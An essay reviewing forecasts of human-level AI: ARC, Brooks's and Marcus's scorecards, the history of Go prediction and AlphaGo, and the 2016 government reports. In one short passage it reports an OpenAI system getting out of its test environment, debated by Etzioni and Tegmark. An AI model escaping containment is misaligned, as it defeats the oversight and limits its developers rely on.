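On Chollet's measure, a system scores well if it masters unfamiliar tasks with little built-in knowledge and practice. To test for this, he published ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorising earlier puzzles should not help much.

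Chollet's definition fits what people admire in a quick learner, but it allows a system to be useful without being very intelligent. A system that needed a thousand lifetimes of practice could still do most human jobs, and it would then count as human-level AI under any of the survey definitions.

### Rutherford, Szilard and a list of names

Russell answered the sceptics with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told The New Yorker that AI also needed more breakthroughs, but that "those can happen overnight".

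The story is a good answer to "eons away" because it shows that an expert can be confidently wrong about his own field, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is near. Russell chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong, and someone on the other side could cite Herbert Simon's overoptimistic forecast of 1957. Szilard and others also needed nearly 12 more years to build the bomb, so the breakthrough itself gave some warning.

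In MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell argued that the risks of advanced AI deserved attention even if it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" when he interpreted his poll of AAAI fellows. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that poll and was still worried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In his published response, Etzioni accepted that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but left most of their differences for time to settle.

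In 2015, Scott Alexander listed researchers who were worried about AI in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to sceptics who suggested that nobody who understood AI was worried. The list included Russell, Legg, Richard Sutton and David McAllester, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would eventually design better versions of themselves. He had also led a panel on AI's long-term effects at a meeting of researchers in Asilomar, California, and told The New Yorker it would be hubris to claim 99% certainty of safety for fifty years.

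A list of worried researchers is enough to refute the claim that "no serious researcher is worried", but it doesn't show how common the worry was. Alexander thought the two camps were closer than they sounded, because both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and neither wanted to panic or ban research. That was a fair description of Etzioni, but not of Ng, who said he could not see how to work on the problem productively.

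### The talk of an AI winter in 2018

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a widely read blog post called *AI winter is well on its way*. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after the technology disappoints. Piekniewski argued that deep learning needed ever more computing power for modest gains, and that self-driving cars, its most visible promise, were in trouble. An Uber self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier.

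Brooks also expected disillusionment, predicting on 1 January 2018 that the popular press would run stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. Hype was common at the time, and 37% of respondents to one survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI expected it within five to ten years.

Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would be late, but the AI winter he predicted did not come. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following year, and spending on deep learning has since grown enormously. He had based his forecast for all of deep learning on self-driving cars, and the method proved far easier to deploy for text, partly because a chatbot's mistakes are less dangerous than a car's.

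### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January since he made them. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up pretty well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He closed the last of those dated before 2030 in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Seven on robotics and AI remain open, including an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030) and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog (no earlier than 2048).

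His predictions about robots have been his most accurate. He predicted that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he had not seen a reliable demonstration of a robot helping with even one of these tasks. He also thought that a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to just inside the front door in 2025 or later, and no one had done so by mid-2026.

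Other results depend on how he marks them. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts this prediction as a success because large language models took off in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. The credit seems generous, since language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard.

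He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's San Francisco taxis have carried passengers without a driver for years, and the service looks very much like what he ruled out. Brooks objects that remote staff can give the cars instructions, and that gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. There is some evidence that the remote help matters. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

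A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, so Brooks's date of 2030 for a mouse-level AI would be correct even if one arrived in 2300. The scorecard is good evidence that people oversold robots and cars, but weak evidence about how far off human-level AI is. It also includes hardly any predictions about desk work, where progress has been fastest. In the 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and used this to show how far AI was from improving itself. That gap closed in less than a decade. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and Brooks credits coding assistants with "real progress".

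### Marcus's ten limits today

The limits in Marcus's 2018 paper have fared unevenly.

| Limit in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs very large amounts of data | Holds for training, though models can pick up a task from a few examples |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | Partly holds; one model now handles many subjects, but its performance is uneven |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses | Mostly gone in practice |
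| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated | Mostly gone in practice |
| Is not transparent | Holds |
| Does not combine well with prior knowledge | Partly holds; models absorb a great deal from text but do not readily update it |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Partly holds; models can reason about causes in words, but researchers dispute how deep this goes |
| Presumes a stable world | Partly holds; search tools supply recent facts to a model whose training has ended |
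| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Holds |
| Is hard to engineer with | Holds, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in a new setting |

By this count, four of the limits still hold, four hold in part and two have mostly gone. Marcus was right about reliability and opacity, which still trouble users of these systems. He was less right about what the limits would prevent, since a method with most of these faults has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which few readers of the paper in 2018 would have thought possible. Marcus can reply that the leading systems now work with search engines, code and proof checkers, which makes them partly the hybrids he asked for.

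Marcus's short-range forecasts have been good. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He is almost certainly right about 2026.

### Ng, Etzioni and Chollet today

In 2015, Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a newsletter at the start of 2026, he proposed a test for AGI. A judge would give a machine several days of work on a computer with internet access, as an employer might train a remote worker, and the machine would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person. Ng still thinks companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI, but his proposal suggests he thinks someone might soon want to try such a test.

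The evidence from Etzioni's canaries is mixed. Language models now do well on Winograd schemas, and driverless taxis operate with human help, but no AI has replaced a human doctor across the whole job. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he described AI agents as "power tools, but still tools". He said one request might save him an hour and a half, while a nearly identical one produced garbage.

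Etzioni's view has changed more on whether the dangers deserve attention now. In 2015 he thought the subject too remote to be productive. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes his debate with the physicist Max Tegmark about an OpenAI system that had got out of its test environment that summer. They disagreed over whether this was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

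Language models did poorly on ARC, Chollet's puzzle set, for about five years. The winner of its first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing. Chollet called this a genuine advance in adapting to new problems, but not AGI, since o3 still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He released a harder version in March 2025. He has since said that he expects AGI around 2030, although he still doubts that making language models larger would be enough.

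## Forecasts for the game of Go and what AlphaGo changed

Nobody can fully score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives, and even then people may disagree about whether it has. Forecasts about Go avoid both problems because it is clear whether a program has beaten the best human players, and one did in March 2016. Several people had predicted when this would happen, so it is possible to check who was right and why.

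### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A chess program works through possible moves and replies for as long as it has time, then scores the positions it reaches. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, gave two reasons why this fails at Go. A player can have more than 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 40 in chess, so the number of possible games grows far faster. The bigger problem is scoring positions. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, but a single Go stone is worth little, and the outcome depends more on which groups of stones will survive.

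Around 2005, programmers found a method, Monte Carlo tree search, that avoids scoring positions. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many thousands of times, and favors moves that lead to more wins. By 2014, this method had made the best programs as good as very strong amateurs. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who worked on a Go program, thought that not scoring positions was the best solution. They expected programs to match grand masters "eventually", although progress had slowed.

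AlphaGo went back to evaluating positions, but it learned to do so from examples. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its two main parts, a *policy network* that suggests moves and a *value network* that estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million positions from the improved copy's games.

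AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulated game, it chose the move with the highest value of roughly

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result in the simulations so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. The search first favors moves with a high P. As N grows, the second term shrinks and Q counts for more. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end.

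### The forecasts

In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the New York Times suggested that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, according to *Notch one more for computers*.

David Levy had a much better record than the newspaper. Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against the world chess champion in 1997. For Go, he had been predicting a date around 2035 since the 1990s. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he explained that strong Go players often can't say why a move is good, except in vague terms such as one side's stones having "better shape". He reasoned that progress would be slow if programmers couldn't get this knowledge out of experts. Levy was right about the experts,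 but AlphaGo could learn from their moves without needing explanations.

Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial Go programs. In May 2014 Wired quoted him on when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap: "I think maybe ten years." He added that he did not like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints part of the article, also mentions a similar ten-year forecast made in 2007 by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer. Hsu's timing was very good, but like Shane Legg's forecast for AGI, his was less accurate about the method. He thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in beating the best players, and AlphaGo relied on them.

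The best-known group forecast comes from June 2012, when the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. A panel moderator asked when computers would beat the best human players at Go. Ken Thompson, a computer chess pioneer and co-inventor of Unix, answered first and warned that nearly everyone at a chess event around 1980 had been too optimistic about a similar question. The moderator then asked the audience for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and going down by ten. A fair number still had their hands up at ten years. One man thought it would take less than ten, and people laughed.

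Nobody recorded how the Turing Award winners voted, although the story is often told as a failure by the field's most eminent people. The organisers had expected 33 winners of the award, computing's highest honour, to attend, but the whole audience could vote and many people never raised a hand. The question was also confusing, because some people seem to have understood "50 years" as "within 50 years" and others as "about 50 years from now". Someone who expected a win in nine years might have chosen ten. Thompson's warning probably made people more cautious too. The man who said less than ten years was right, but part of his reasoning, that computers were getting better at analysing facial expressions, was unrelated to Go.

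In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, plotted how the ratings of Go programs had risen over time, extended the line, and found that it would pass the best humans in about four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said that superhuman Go was five years away at most.

| Forecast | Made in | Date implied | Compared with March 2016 |
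|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times: perhaps a hundred years or more | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Levy: around 2035 | 1990s onward | 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Hsu: about ten years | 2007 | 2017 | About 1 year too late |
| Yamashita: about four years | 2011 | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| Turing centenary audience: nearly all ten years or more | 2012 | 2022 or later | At least 6 years too late |
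| Coulom: maybe ten years | 2014 | 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling: five years at most | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | Right |

Nobody had surveyed Go programmers systematically, so these are the forecasts people happened to remember, and embarrassing forecasts are easier to remember. Even so, the experts clearly disagreed. Coulom and Bowling both knew game-playing programs well, and they gave very different forecasts within a year of each other.

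### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in London from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. They also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two of them. DeepMind kept the result secret until its paper came out in Nature in late January 2016.

Most experts whom journalists asked still expected AlphaGo to lose to Lee Sedol in March. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the improvement "completely unexpected and unprecedented" but predicted that Lee would win. Jonathan Schaeffer, a co-author of *Go-bot, go*, said he would bet on the human. He explained in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that chess programs had started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion.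 He thought AlphaGo might need another year or two. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance.

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, but he lost 4–1. He had judged AlphaGo by its published games against Fan. That would have been reasonable with a human opponent, who would not improve much in five months. DeepMind later rated the version that played in Seoul nearly 600 points above the one that had beaten Fan. On this scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

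### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Silver and his co-authors wrote in their paper that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said in 2000 or 2002 that the win was at least ten years off was correct. The 2014 work is the Wired article with Coulom's forecast, which was "maybe ten years", not at least ten. The claim still reflects what many people in the Go world thought. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, said the feeling among players had been that it would take "another 10 years or so".

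AlphaGo's success looks less surprising given the ratings of earlier programs. In mid-2012, Zen, a program written largely by one person, was ranked 5 dan on KGS, a popular Go server. Amateur dan ranks rise with skill, and each is worth about one handicap stone. The best humans were perhaps five stones stronger than Zen, and programs had been improving by about a stone a year for decades. At that rate, programs would have beaten the best humans in about 2017, so AlphaGo was only a year or so early.

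But progress had slowed by 2015. Silver and his team listed both Zen and Crazy Stone at 6 dan, only one rank higher than about three years earlier. They rated Crazy Stone at 1929 and Fan Hui at 2908, a gap of 979 points, or about 4.3 ranks at 230 points per rank. Programs would have caught up with Fan around 2020 at the old rate of one rank a year, but not until about 2028 at the rate of the previous three years.

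Coulom's ten years therefore fits the recent slow progress, while Yamashita's four years fits the longer record. These estimates could be off by a year or two, because the ratings of programs and professionals are hard to compare. AlphaGo is better described as a few years early than as a decade early, unless one assumes the slowdown would have continued.

There were good reasons not to assume that. A University of Alberta timeline shows that teams at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh had trained networks to predict expert Go moves by early 2015. Facebook's Go program then gained two or three ranks in a few months with the help of neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used them briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. As early as May 2014, a reader asked in the comments on *The Mystery of Go* whether anyone had tried deep networks and reinforcement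 learning on the game, but expected that the result would not match the best programs.

### Method, machines and staff

Most of AlphaGo's jump in strength came from its networks. DeepMind tested versions with parts removed, all running on one machine. Without either network, AlphaGo had a rating of 1457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2890.

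The version that beat Fan ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and had a rating of 3140. The extra hardware added 250 points, a little more than one rank, compared with more than 1,400 for the two networks. These figures understate the importance of hardware, because DeepMind also needed 50 graphics processors for about three weeks to train the first policy network and for another week to train the value network. A hobbyist with the same idea could not easily have done that in 2012.

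DeepMind also put far more people on the problem. The Nature paper has 20 authors, including Ilya Sutskever, while Zen was mostly one person's work and Facebook had one or two people on its program. After the Fan match, Levy wrote that his mistake had been overlooking the possibility that Demis Hassabis would decide to work on Go.

Extrapolating from the ratings could not show what would happen if a rich company took up the problem, because the ratings measured what a few people could do with modest computers. Yamashita's forecast was nearly right partly because two errors cancelled out. Progress slowed soon after he made it, then a much larger effort than the trend assumed made up the difference.

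### Poggio and the captions

Tomaso Poggio made a similar mistake in October 2014, when he said that image description was at least twenty years away. Google announced its captioning system on 17 November. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) wrote in *A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words* that they had got "a bit closer" to what people do easily.

Google's captioning system joined two existing kinds of network, one that recognised images and one that generated sentences. AlphaGo was also mostly a combination of existing methods. Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that its main novelty was how DeepMind had combined them, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in the same magazine that its algorithms contained no genuinely new insights. Poggio and Levy both thought that something fundamental was missing, when researchers already had the parts and needed to put them together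 with enough data and computing power. Outsiders can't easily see when researchers are about to do this, and Google must already have been working on its captioning system when Poggio gave his interview.

Poggio could still argue, as he did to Khatchadourian, that Google's system did not understand the pictures. Levy wrote, "Well, I was wrong," about Go, because the rules decide who wins and he could not make a similar argument.

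Poggio's and Levy's errors suggest that researchers can be too pessimistic about AI even in their own field, but they don't show that researchers usually are. People rarely write articles about hard problems that stayed hard, and most of the robots that experts expected in this period have come late.

### What the match implied for general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was among those who took AlphaGo as a sign that human-level AI might be closer than they had thought. In January 2016, after DeepMind announced the win over Fan, he wrote on Facebook that it was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He had told people privately that he would worry if a neural network suddenly did much better at Go than the trend predicted.

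He argued that people play Go largely by intuition, which chess-style search can't reproduce. If a network could learn something like that intuition, and similar networks could learn many Atari games, he thought perhaps human intelligence was not so complicated and existing algorithms already contained some of its foundations. He did not claim that deep learning itself would lead all the way to human-level AI, and he gave no date.

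Yudkowsky also cited the Nature paper's claim that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden jump in ability. The ratings weaken this part of the argument, since the jump may have been only a few years and a much larger team was responsible. His point about intuition does not depend on the size of the jump, and it has held up better. Within a few years, neural networks had learned to write fluent prose, which also depends on knowledge that people can't fully put into rules.

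Other researchers were impressed but unworried. The computer scientist Michael Littman wrote *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) a few days after the match, calling the win "relatively narrow". Go has several features that make it easy to learn by practice:

- The rules never change, and both players can see the whole board.
- A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so practice costs little.
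- Every game ends with a clear winner.

Unlike AlphaGo, a manager deciding whether to open a new office can't try the decision a million times and may not know for years whether it worked. AlphaGo could not play chess or hold a conversation. DeepMind had used fairly general methods to build a very narrow system.

This is a good objection to the view that AlphaGo itself was close to human-level AI, but Yudkowsky's claim was about the methods. A critic who wanted to answer him had to show that learned intuition would not work outside closed games, and in 2016 nobody knew whether it would. Most researchers seem to have been unmoved. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues later that year still put human-level machine intelligence 45 years away.

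AlphaGo also changed how some people thought about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. The first Go program dates from 1968, according to AI Impacts, and programs took more than four decades to reach strong amateur level. AlphaGo went from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. If the range of human skill is similarly narrow in other fields, a system might be clearly worse than people for years, then surpass them soon after matching them. However, chess programs took much longer to cross the same range, and Go is weak evidence about tasks that can't be practised in simulation.

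### AlphaGo Zero and the ten-year retrospective

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. This removed the possible objection that AlphaGo had succeeded by copying human experts. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two and took only the positions of the stones as input. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong discussion from the week of the match, records Hassabis's estimate that this kind of learning would take a few months.

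Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his view that a simple system could surpass human ability very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that computer scientists had often found simple tools that worked very well on one class of problems, and that AlphaGo Zero was another example. Go alone could not settle the disagreement. AlphaGo Zero's training used an enormous amount of compute, which became important to OpenAI's argument about compute the following year.

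Koch had already suggested in 2016 that self-play might be "the beating heart of any intelligent system", and Sutskever told Musk in a 2017 email that he expected AGI to come from AI systems competing in simulation. The most general systems of the next few years were instead language models. They learned from text that people had written, much as the first AlphaGo had learned from human games, and they did not need a task with a clear winner.

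Reinforcement learning has since returned as a way to improve language models, and it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The Riemann hypothesis is far harder than anything in a board game, but the program Lean can accept or reject a proof of it as clearly as the rules of Go decide a winner. The sceptics' objection that Go has a clear goal was therefore a fair guide to where AI would advance fastest, though few people in 2016 would have guessed how much valuable intellectual work also has a clear goal.

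On the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) described AlphaGo in *From games to biology and beyond* as the start of the modern era of AI and repeated that it had come a decade before many experts thought possible. He traced several later systems to it. The clearest case is AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaGo's kind of search and reinforcement learning. Together with another DeepMind system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, is less closely related to AlphaGo. It learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, not by playing against an opponent.

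Hassabis also wrote that the latest versions of Google's Gemini model use some of AlphaGo's techniques, and that search and planning will be critical for AGI. But he now wants an AGI to show more originality than AlphaGo did in its second game against Lee, when it played a move so unusual that commentators took it for a mistake. He thinks an AGI should be able to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Training a system to do that would be much harder than training it to play Go, because no program can quickly check whether people will still find a new game worth studying after centuries of play.

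## Government and university panels of 2016

Between September 2016 and January 2017, a Stanford panel, the White House, a committee of British MPs, a US Senate subcommittee and a group of scientists advising the Pentagon published reports or heard testimony on AI. None of them named a year for general AI, their usual term for human-level AI. The White House came closest to naming one, and its officials sounded more certain than their evidence justified.

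### Stanford's panel on life in 2030

Stanford University has hosted the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence since 2014. The study reviews the state of AI every five years and is meant to run for at least a century. A panel of 17 people wrote its first review, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Most were academic AI researchers, and the others were a few people from industry and experts in law and economics. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the panel, and Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni were members. No one from DeepMind was on the panel, and OpenAI did not yet exist when the panel formed in autumn 2015.

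The project's standing committee asked the panel how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel dealt only briefly with when human-level AI would arrive, because the committee had not asked about it. The members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. They also doubted that a race of superhuman robots was possible.

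They based this on the state of the technology. No approach they considered amounted to general-purpose AI, and each application took years of research and "a careful, unique construction". This was a fair description of 2016, but it stopped being true well before 2030. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions.

The panel was much more hopeful about robotics. It expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon and robots to give elderly people more physical help. Brooks's later scorecard shows that little of that help had arrived by mid-2026.

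### The White House and "at least decades"

On 12 October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A subcommittee responsible for advising on AI policy and monitoring the technology wrote the report. Its members were officials from 20 federal departments and agencies, including the CIA and NASA, and from several White House offices. The subcommittee helped run five public workshops, which drew more than 2,000 people, and received 161 written comments.

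The officials defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". They wrote that they shared the consensus of private-sector experts that nobody would achieve it "for at least decades". In the cover letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years (by late 2036).

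They argued that researchers had tried for decades to broaden narrow systems into general ones and had made little headway. Each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods. They also pointed out that past predictions had been too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

These are reasons to doubt an early date, but they don't show that experts agreed on a late one. The officials cited no poll for the consensus. In a footnote to the sentence claiming it, they gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, and experts who expected general AI in 2030 didn't agree that it was "at least decades" away.

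Sixteen pages later, the White House report did cite a poll by Müller and Bostrom, in which half of respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the report's view that it was "very unlikely" by 2036. Even for the poll's more cautious group, the most cited researchers, a straight line from a 10% chance in 2024 to 50% in 2050 gives about 28% by 2036, which few people would call very unlikely. The report's definition was stricter than the poll's "most human professions", which may explain part of the gap.

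The officials also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. They used this finding to show that monitoring AI would be difficult, but it also applies to their own 20-year forecast.

### What the commenters had written

The consensus might instead have come from the workshops, where leading researchers said there was no clear path to general AI, or from the written comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints excerpts from 14 comments that dealt with safety or the long term. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, came closest to the official wording when it wrote that most experts thought broadly intelligent, superhuman AI was "decades away and might never be realized". The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence,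 and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought general AI unlikely in the near term.

The companies and laboratories in these excerpts gave no dates. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that "over the very long term" AI systems would have to understand their users' values, and recommended public funding so that researchers could start early. Google and its sister company X discussed research on safety. A commenter from Boeing warned that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI told the White House that experts were highly uncertain about the future of AI.

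MIRI chose these excerpts for their subject, so they can't show what all 161 commenters thought. They suggest that "decades away" was more the view of the professional societies than of the companies trying to build general AI. It was probably the majority view in 2016, but opinions varied too widely for it to be a consensus.

Obama expressed the uncertainty better than his officials did. In an interview with Wired that autumn, he said general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and might arrive in "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", or perhaps never. He wanted benchmarks that would show that it was coming, so that a later generation could work out what to do.

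### Whether the policy follows from the date

The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on more advanced systems and how to manage them. Their stated argument did not rely on general AI being decades away.

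That claim, which would make the date irrelevant, is plausible only if general AI is far away. A government that expected it within ten years might want limits on the most powerful systems, a large programme of research on controlling them, or talks with rival countries. Better privacy rules would achieve none of these. The surveys did not support enough confidence in a late date to justify the claim. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, so even a one-in-four chance of general AI by 2036 would be a reason to start early.

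The officials also made a weaker claim, that concern about superintelligence should not be the main driver of AI policy. This is much easier to defend, and it fits their recommendations. They wanted their subcommittee to watch for milestones and report to senior leaders, the government to monitor progress abroad, and companies to tell the government when a milestone was near. These were sensible, inexpensive steps for a government unsure when human-level AI would arrive.

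Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone, and it is now possible to see how well they would have worked.

| Sign that general AI may be approaching | Example given in 2016 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person | Not reached |
| One method replaces several | A single method for problems that used to need different ones | Largely reached, by language models |
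| Skills transfer to new tasks | A model trained to translate English into Spanish soon learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached, by language models |

GPT-3 already showed the second and third signs to some degree in 2020, but the housecleaning robot has still not arrived. The officials also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. This has happened. In 2023, for example, OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and the details of its training.

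### Reactions to the White House report

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Although MIRI was very worried about superintelligence, it did not expect general AI soon either, and its own comment had advised against broad regulation. It wanted research on controlling advanced AI, and the White House had now endorsed some of this research. The officials had also discussed a recent paper on open problems in AI safety and cited one of MIRI's publications.

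Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, welcomed the report for the opposite reason. His *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) praised it for ignoring worries that machines would supplant people. He called programs like AlphaGo "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. MIRI and Bundy could both approve of the report because the officials took the long-term risk seriously enough to fund research on it but changed little else in response.

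The officials had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, disagreed with this comparison in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen a milder comparison to avoid alarming people.

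Hibbard's objection concerned the size of AI's impact, not its timing. He argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce better ones. Neither this argument nor Hawking's similar one in 2014 gives a date, but Hibbard's policy proposal doesn't need one. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he thought the White House's recommendations on openness were weak because it had understated AI's impact. A right to know would have been easier to introduce in 2016, before companies had billions of dollars invested in keeping their methods secret.

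### MPs and senators

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day as the White House report. The committee's 14 MPs had looked into what robots and AI could do and what legal and social problems they raised. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), they had received written submissions for a hearing in May from the AAAI and the Royal Society, and from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, together with three other organisations concerned with long-term risks.

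Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of Star Wars, and that existing systems had "narrow and specific roles". Her evidence was much the same as the Stanford panel's. The comparison with Star Wars is not very informative, since a Star Wars robot needs a capable body and a program could do most office work without one.

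The MPs' views on policy were close to the White House's. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* reported that Mathias thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. The committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology, according to *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published a longer report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which concentrated on AI already in use or close to it and proposed five principles for an ethical code.

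In November 2016 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." This differed from the White House's picture of a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

He gave no date. By "general" he meant systems with several abilities that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble, which is less than human-level AI. Today's language models fit that description well. He also warned that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades", and asked the government to sponsor contests, measure progress and forecast it, so that people could tell real advances from hype. In 2018 he argued before the House that computing trends made near-term AGI worth taking seriously.

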